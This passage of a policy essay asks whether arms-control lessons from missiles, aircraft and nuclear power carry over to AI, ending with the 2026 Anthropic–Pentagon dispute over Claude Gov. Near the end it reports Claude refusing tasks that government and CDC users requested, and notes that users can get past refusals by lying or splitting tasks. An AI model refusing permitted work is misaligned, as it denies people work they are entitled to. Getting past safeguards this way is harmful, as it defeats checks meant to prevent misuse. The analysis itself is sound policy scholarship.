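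If that changes, a new missile treaty might need inspectors in rocket factories. Governments might accept this while long-range rockets have only a few uses. But private companies now launch far more rockets than they did in 1970, and they would have trade secrets to protect. Vaynman and Volpe count launching payloads as one use, no matter how many customers pay for it, so their integration rating may understate how much an inspector could learn at a commercial factory.

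### Weaknesses in the evidence

Vaynman and Volpe themselves rated the technologies, with help from research assistants, when the outcomes were already on record. A researcher who knows that talks failed may be more likely to see a detection problem. Ratings by coders who did not know the outcomes would be a better test.

Counting the agreements shows which half of the theory has more support.

| Ratings | Cases | Cases with some agreement |
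|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | 16 |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | 1 |

Governments reached some agreement in all 18 cases where the technology was easy to distinguish, but in only 4 of the 11 where it was hard. Three of the 18 were limits imposed on defeated countries. The evidence that integration matters is much weaker. Among the technologies that are hard to distinguish, governments reached agreements in three of six cases at one level of integration and one of five at the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the technologies without agreements, such as cyber weapons, are also fairly new, so governments have had less time to negotiate.

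Chemical and biological weapons show how much the theory can depend on a single judgement. For the period since 1953, both are rated as having few military uses and many civilian ones, with the two kinds of use hard to tell apart. But Vaynman and Volpe put biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons with the technologies that have few uses. Each placement matches what happened, since the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a strict one. If both weapons were in the same group, one of them would count against the theory.

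The prediction for technologies that are hard to distinguish but have few uses can also fit opposite outcomes. Vaynman and Volpe expect the detection problem to be severe but possible to overcome. They count both the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where governments overcame it, and the failed missile freeze of 1964, where they didn't, as strong support. The appendix also reports that American officials privately opposed inspections of factories making re-entry vehicles because the inspections might have revealed secrets about warheads. So disclosure was a serious worry even for a technology with few uses.

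Vaynman and Volpe's data set covers only weapons and the platforms that carry them, so it leaves out components. They rate a dozen excluded technologies as examples, and ten of these, including semiconductors, are widely used and have military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Since no arms control agreement limits them, Vaynman and Volpe argue that including them would have overstated the support for the theory.

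That is true only if export controls don't count as agreements, but elsewhere in the study Vaynman and Volpe count the MTCR as an agreement on drones and cruise missiles. Treating the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers many electronic components, the same way would put several agreements in the dead zone.

Vaynman and Volpe defend counting export controls as arms control because members accept limits on themselves, much as parties to an arms treaty do. But these limits apply to what members sell, not what they own. Members don't have to let a rival inspect their forces, so there is little conflict between detecting violations and keeping military secrets. This is probably why governments can agree on long lists of bearings, chips and machine tools that no arms treaty could cover.

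### Money, harm and the states that came first

Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology decides everything, and other explanations do better for some of the rules.

| Rule | Ease of checking | Commercial value | Possible harm | Interests of states that already had the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile treaties of the 1970s leave out space launchers | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| MTCR exempts airliners and fighters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
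| MTCR restricts space launchers | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| UN bans launches by Iran and North Korea, but not South Korea | No | No | Partly | Yes |

Commercial value best explains why the MTCR exempts crewed aircraft. An F-16 is easy to tell from an airliner, so the negotiators could have restricted fighters and exempted airliners. They exempted both partly because the aircraft market was too large and too old to control. But a valuable market doesn't always protect a technology. Congress put American commercial satellites on the munitions list even though they had one.

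Governments cared about rockets because of the harm they could do. The MTCR's founders set its limits with a crude nuclear weapon in mind, and the Security Council acted against Iran and North Korea because of their nuclear programmes. But the possible harm doesn't explain why a fighter that carries a nuclear bomb is exempt while a satellite launcher isn't.

Every row of the table fits the interests of the states that already had the technology. The MTCR's founders sold aircraft and already had missiles or launchers, or had allies that did. All five permanent members of the Security Council have their own missiles. Some scholars explain the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the same way, as a bargain in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep other states from getting the bomb.

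Self-interest can be too easy an explanation, however, because almost any rule suits somebody who helped to write it. The MTCR's controls on launchers also threatened its founders' joint space projects, and its rules on large drones later cost American companies sales. A simple account based on self-interest would not have predicted rules that hurt the United States, their main sponsor, for so long.

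The explanations work best together. Possible harm gives governments a reason to act, and commercial value and the interests of powerful states affect which technologies they are willing to restrict. How easily they can check compliance limits the kind of agreement they can reach.

### Civil nuclear power

Nuclear power has a dual-use problem much like that of launchers. Most power stations need uranium in which 3 to 5% of the atoms are uranium-235, the kind that splits most easily. A bomb typically needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can make both, and reaching 4.5% takes about 70% of the work needed to reach 90% if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Reactors also produce plutonium, which a country can extract to make new fuel or a bomb.

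Vaynman and Volpe rate nuclear technology as limited to a few uses, but with civilian and military uses that are hard to distinguish, so they expect governments to accept close inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian nuclear material. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry, but didn't mention risks to the rest of their armed forces. Inspections could also help West Germany show the Soviet Union that it wasn't secretly building a bomb.

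Researchers have studied whether civilian nuclear assistance leads to weapons, a question similar to whether a space programme leads to missiles. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that countries receiving such assistance were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. This was true even of assistance that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. In a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations about a later book, Fuhrmann adds that the effect was stronger if a country faced an international crisis after receiving the assistance.

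This is probably because civilian help makes a weapons programme cheaper. A government that would never have started a programme from nothing may be tempted to start one when it feels threatened and already has trained people and a reactor. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. If Fuhrmann is right, this is good evidence for the weak association claim, that a shared technical base makes arming easier.

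A correlation could also arise because governments that already want a bomb look for civilian nuclear help. Suppliers' choices may matter too. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* examined more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided suppliers, who were more interested in strengthening political relationships. This makes it less likely that suppliers were carefully avoiding risky customers, but it doesn't show what the customers wanted.

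Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). In other research, Matthew Kroenig has linked proliferation to sensitive assistance, which means help with the steps closest to a bomb, such as enriching uranium. If most of the danger lies there, suppliers could restrict only that small part of the trade.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, challenges the wider fear that nuclear power leads to nuclear weapons, finding that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek the bomb, or to get it once they had started trying. According to *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017), more than 15 countries have pursued nuclear weapons since the first power reactor opened in the 1950s. Of these,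 only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan began after starting an energy programme. Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but no nuclear power stations.

Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but argues that it also creates political obstacles. A country with such a programme buys equipment abroad, which gives foreign intelligence agencies a chance to watch or infiltrate the programme. Its reactors and research centres are easy to find, and inspectors usually visit them. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, because other governments can stop supplying fuel and equipment. These obstacles exist largely because governments feared that nuclear power would spread the bomb, so Miller calls the fear partly "a self-defeating prophecy".

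Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because Fuhrmann counts cooperation agreements, which include research reactors and training, while Miller looks at programmes to generate electricity. Miller's result is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because so few countries have tried to build a bomb. Five countries with energy programmes started weapons programmes. If an average of 2.5 would have done so without their energy programmes, chance alone would produce five or more about 11% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%, so a study could miss a real doubling of the risk.

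Miller's argument about sanctions probably applies to rockets too, but only where a space programme depends on foreign suppliers. Brazil joined the MTCR partly so that it could import rocket technology. North Korea has no foreign launch customers and few open suppliers to lose, so the threat of sanctions gives other governments little influence over it.

Iran's case shows the benefits and limits of monitoring a civilian programme. Its right to peaceful nuclear technology under the treaty gave it an argument for enriching uranium, but inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies followed the work for about two decades. Other governments responded with sanctions and then with the 2015 agreement. A Belfer Center task force recounts that in June 2025 Israel and the United States used military force to stop Iran from getting closer to a bomb.

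## Does the aerospace record apply to AI?

An inspector can weigh, count or photograph a rocket, but the main part of a modern AI system is a file of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust during training until the system does its job well. Companies now sell the same general model, meaning the weights and the software that runs them, to people who want to draft letters, find faults in software or analyse intelligence reports. The aerospace record is a good guide to AI if civil and military AI are different products, as an airliner and a cruise missile are, but a much poorer one if they are the same product with different users.

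### Drexler on products and their technology base

Eric Drexler made an argument that favours the comparison in his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, although he was mainly concerned with a different danger. People who worry about very capable AI often imagine a single agent, a system that plans and acts to reach a goal. Drexler expects AI to develop instead as a growing range of services, each doing a limited task in a limited time. Some of those services do AI research, so the technology can improve quickly without any one system trying to make itself more powerful. In his words, "a technology base is not inherently in itself an agent". Agents are products that people may or may not build from it.

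Drexler's example of a highly capable system that is not an agent is a translator. To translate chemistry textbooks and novels better than any person, it would need to know a great deal about chemistry and human motives, but it would only turn one string of characters into another. He counts a self-driving car as an agent, though one with a narrow task, because it has to plan and act. Developers could use the method that trains a useful service to train a program that tries to make as much money as it can online, and he thinks such a program could do real harm.

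The Breguet range equation applies to both the Boeing 787-10 and the Tomahawk cruise missile, but regulators don't treat this as a reason to ground the airliner. If AI products differ as much as those two machines do, a government could ban a dangerous one and still allow an AI translator.

This is a good answer to the strong association claim, under which we would have to condemn the translator along with everything else developers build by the same methods. It helps less with dual use, because Drexler separates agents from other systems, and a military system may not be an agent. He deliberately chose military planning as a hard case. He expects commanders to want several plans that balance the effect on enemy forces, civilian deaths and international opinion differently, and to keep the decision for themselves. Such a planning system might never act on its own, but it would still help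 to fight a war. Drexler thinks people should worry more about human decision makers using AI than about AI systems acting for themselves.

Products have also become less distinct from one another since 2018. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case about the language model Claude, the model can act as an agent when a user gives it access to tools. A competent programmer can connect a model to tools in a day.

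### One model for many users

Turning civil aerospace technology into a weapon takes engineering, as it did when India built the Agni missile and Fire Point built the Flamingo. A general-purpose AI model may need no redesign for military use. The same model can help a supermarket plan its deliveries or an army plan its supplies, depending on what the user asks.

Weights are also easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would fill a one-terabyte file, which a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could send abroad in about 13 minutes. The original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice. Unlike a stolen jet engine, stolen weights can be duplicated, so the thief can run as many copies as they have computers for.

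Inspecting an AI model's file shows little about its use, because a hospital and a military headquarters can run the same file. Testers can find out what the model can do, but to learn what its owner does with it, they would need records of users' requests, and an army's requests would reveal its plans.

In their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the "dead zone" of their theory because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and there are many of both. The first problem is the more serious obstacle to an agreement, because that half of the theory has better evidence.

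The chips that run AI are easier to control than the weights, and training a model takes far more of them than using it does. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as a leading chip of 2023, and training keeps it 40% busy, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 30,000 such chips for 96 days. The chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts and need a building that satellites can easily find. Running a copy of this hypothetical model would take only 16 of them. Even for the large building, a photograph can't show what the data centre is computing, whereas a missile silo has no civilian purpose.

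### Lessons from the Baruch Plan

If aircraft are a poor comparison for AI, early atomic energy may be a better one. Waqar Zaidi, the historian who studied the plans for a League of Nations air force, and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI, examined that comparison in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

In March 1946 an American committee proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run the plants that made bomb material, because it did not believe inspectors could police such plants in national hands. Countries would keep safer activities, such as research with small reactors, under licence. In June Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a revised plan that added punishments no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls worked, while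 the Soviet Union wanted bombs banned first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology is frightening, but that some of the support is shallow or cynical. Secrecy probably did harm by keeping useful knowledge from the public and from many policymakers. Scientists had real influence but needed political skill to use it. Policy came more from "muddling through" than from a grand strategy.

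These lessons are mostly about politics, so they don't depend on AI resembling uranium. But they come from one failed negotiation between two powers that were already becoming enemies, so they are better as warnings than as predictions. The plan is also a technical warning for anyone who hopes to separate safe AI from dangerous AI. The committee relied partly on "denaturing", a treatment meant to make nuclear fuel useless for bombs, and scientists soon cautioned that a country could reverse it.

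### Where governments have drawn lines

The EU AI Act of 2024 excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification". It classifies systems by use, as the Chicago Convention does when it separates civil from state aircraft. If a company sells one system for both civil and military purposes, the Act covers the system but not an army's use of it, so it does not prevent anyone from converting a civil model to military use. The Act also classifies civil models by capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses widespread risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks.

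The United States has concentrated on exports. In January 2025, in the last days of President Biden's term, the Commerce Department issued a rule on AI chips and model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a worldwide licence requirement for the private weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold sorted models by capability. The rule did not cover published weights, just as the MTCR exempts information in the public domain.

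The control on weights was never really tested, because in May 2025, just before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Many people call this a withdrawal, but Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, describes it more narrowly as a decision not to enforce certain requirements.

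Older controls on chips stayed in force. Since November 2023 a company has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any business whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the business is elsewhere. The rule therefore depends on the chip's capability and its user. Design matters only for some less powerful chips, which are exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres.

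In January 2026 the department set conditions for selling certain chips to China. According to the Federal Register (2026), total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers receive. The rules on military users and uses still apply, and the recipient must check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. These conditions restrict sales by capability, user and use, and also limit quantity.

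Export officials never had to deal with remote use of rocket engines, but a Chinese company could rent time on chips in another country without importing any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 therefore requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a later note by Morrison Foerster. The requirement depends mainly on who the user is, and this includes the data centre's customer as well as the chip's owner.

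| Rule | What it sorts by |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, military exclusion | Use |
| EU AI Act, duties for the largest models | Capability |
| US control on weights, January 2025, not enforced | Capability, with published weights exempt |
| US chip rule, November 2023 | Capability and user, with design as a minor test |
| US conditions for chip sales to China, January 2026 | Capability, user, use and quantity |
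| US data-centre rule, November 2026 | Capability and user |

Design matters much less in governing AI than in governing aerospace. A general-purpose AI model would rarely meet a test like "specially designed", which can depend on what a part's developers intended, because the model's developers had no particular product in mind.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American company Anthropic and the US government fought over the terms for Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic has supplied Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used versions called Claude Gov. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect and sometimes block activity Anthropic considers harmful. In Claude Gov the safeguards only record risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The terms let the department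 use the model for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Claude Gov falls somewhere between the US Navy's two versions of the Boeing 737, the C-40 transport and the P-8 submarine hunter. Unlike the changes made to an AI model, though, the P-8's weapons bay is easy to see.

In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit every lawful use. The department made this its general policy in a memo of 9 January, calling for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). Pete Hegseth, the secretary, argued that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces fight, and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. His officials also feared that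 the company could disable or alter the model during a war.

Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for defence. But he argued that current AI was too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

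Neither restriction separates civil from military use. Anthropic accepted most military work, and the surveillance it refused uses ordinary abilities, since combining scattered records about a person takes much the same skill as summarising a company's files. A weapon that waits for a person to approve each target could run the same model as one that doesn't. An inspector therefore couldn't tell from a model's weights whether it was being used within either limit.

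On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said the department would otherwise label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because one treated the company as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. The formal letter that followed was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

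Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply chain risk label under two laws and got opposite results. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company under a 2010 law. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, and that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a 2018 law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for seeing a security risk, and noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested.

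The technical findings are compatible. Anthropic can't access a model after delivering it, but its earlier training affects what the model will refuse. One known case of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the commercial version, so it is weaker evidence about Claude Gov. A commander still has good reason to want a model that won't refuse an order unexpectedly, and the California court accepted that the department may choose whichever supplier it likes. The courts differed over whether the department could also exclude Anthropic as a security risk.

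On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

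In aerospace, a government usually asks a foreign buyer for promises about use, whereas Anthropic wanted such a promise from its own government. A seller's refusal also does little to prevent a use if rivals will supply the same thing, as the United States found when China sold armed drones. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and its competitor OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal at about the time Anthropic lost its place as a supplier.

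### Which aerospace methods carry over

| Aerospace method | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Licences for scarce parts, such as large rocket engines | Licences for advanced chips |
| Separating civil from state aircraft by use | The EU AI Act's military exclusion |
| Range and payload thresholds | Thresholds for training computation, which go out of date |
| Speed limits in satellite navigation receivers | Refusals that developers train into a model, which are less precise |
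| Advance notice of launches | Notice to the EU of very large models, but not of their use |
| Type certification | Tests before release, without an agreed failure rate |
| A licence for each launch | None |
| Visible differences, such as bomb bays and silos | None |

The AI thresholds go out of date because they measure the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. A rocket that can carry 500 kg over 300 km will still be able to do so however much rocketry advances. But AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If they halved the requirement every year, then after four years a model as capable as one at the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations would need about 6 × 10²⁴, which is also below the European threshold.

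A model's refusals are less precise than a receiver's speed limit because a receiver can measure its own speed, while a model has to infer a user's purpose from the request. A user can lie or split a task into pieces that look innocent. The model can also refuse a legitimate user, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found.

Airliner certification would be hard to copy for AI. An airliner's engineers calculate the chance of a catastrophe from the failure rates of individual parts, but nobody knows how to do that for a model with a trillion weights, so testers have to rely on trials. If a model gets through 3,000 independent trials without a serious error, they can be about 95% confident that its error rate in similar conditions is below one in 1,000. Trials of a language model are quick and cheap compared with test flights, but showing an error rate below one in a billion with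 the same confidence would take about three billion error-free trials. In a war, the enemy would also look for conditions that nobody had tested. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy gives less protection than an airliner's second hydraulic system.

Armed forces may not want to wait for such tests. The Department of War memo calls for the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and it lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". It says that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that models don't reliably do what people intend.

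Nobody licenses each use of an AI model as the FAA licenses launches, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor requests as they arrive, refuse some of them and close a customer's account. Aircraft makers don't have this control. Boeing can't stop a 737 in flight if it objects to what the passengers plan to do. An AI company loses this control when a customer runs the model where the company can't monitor it, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov.
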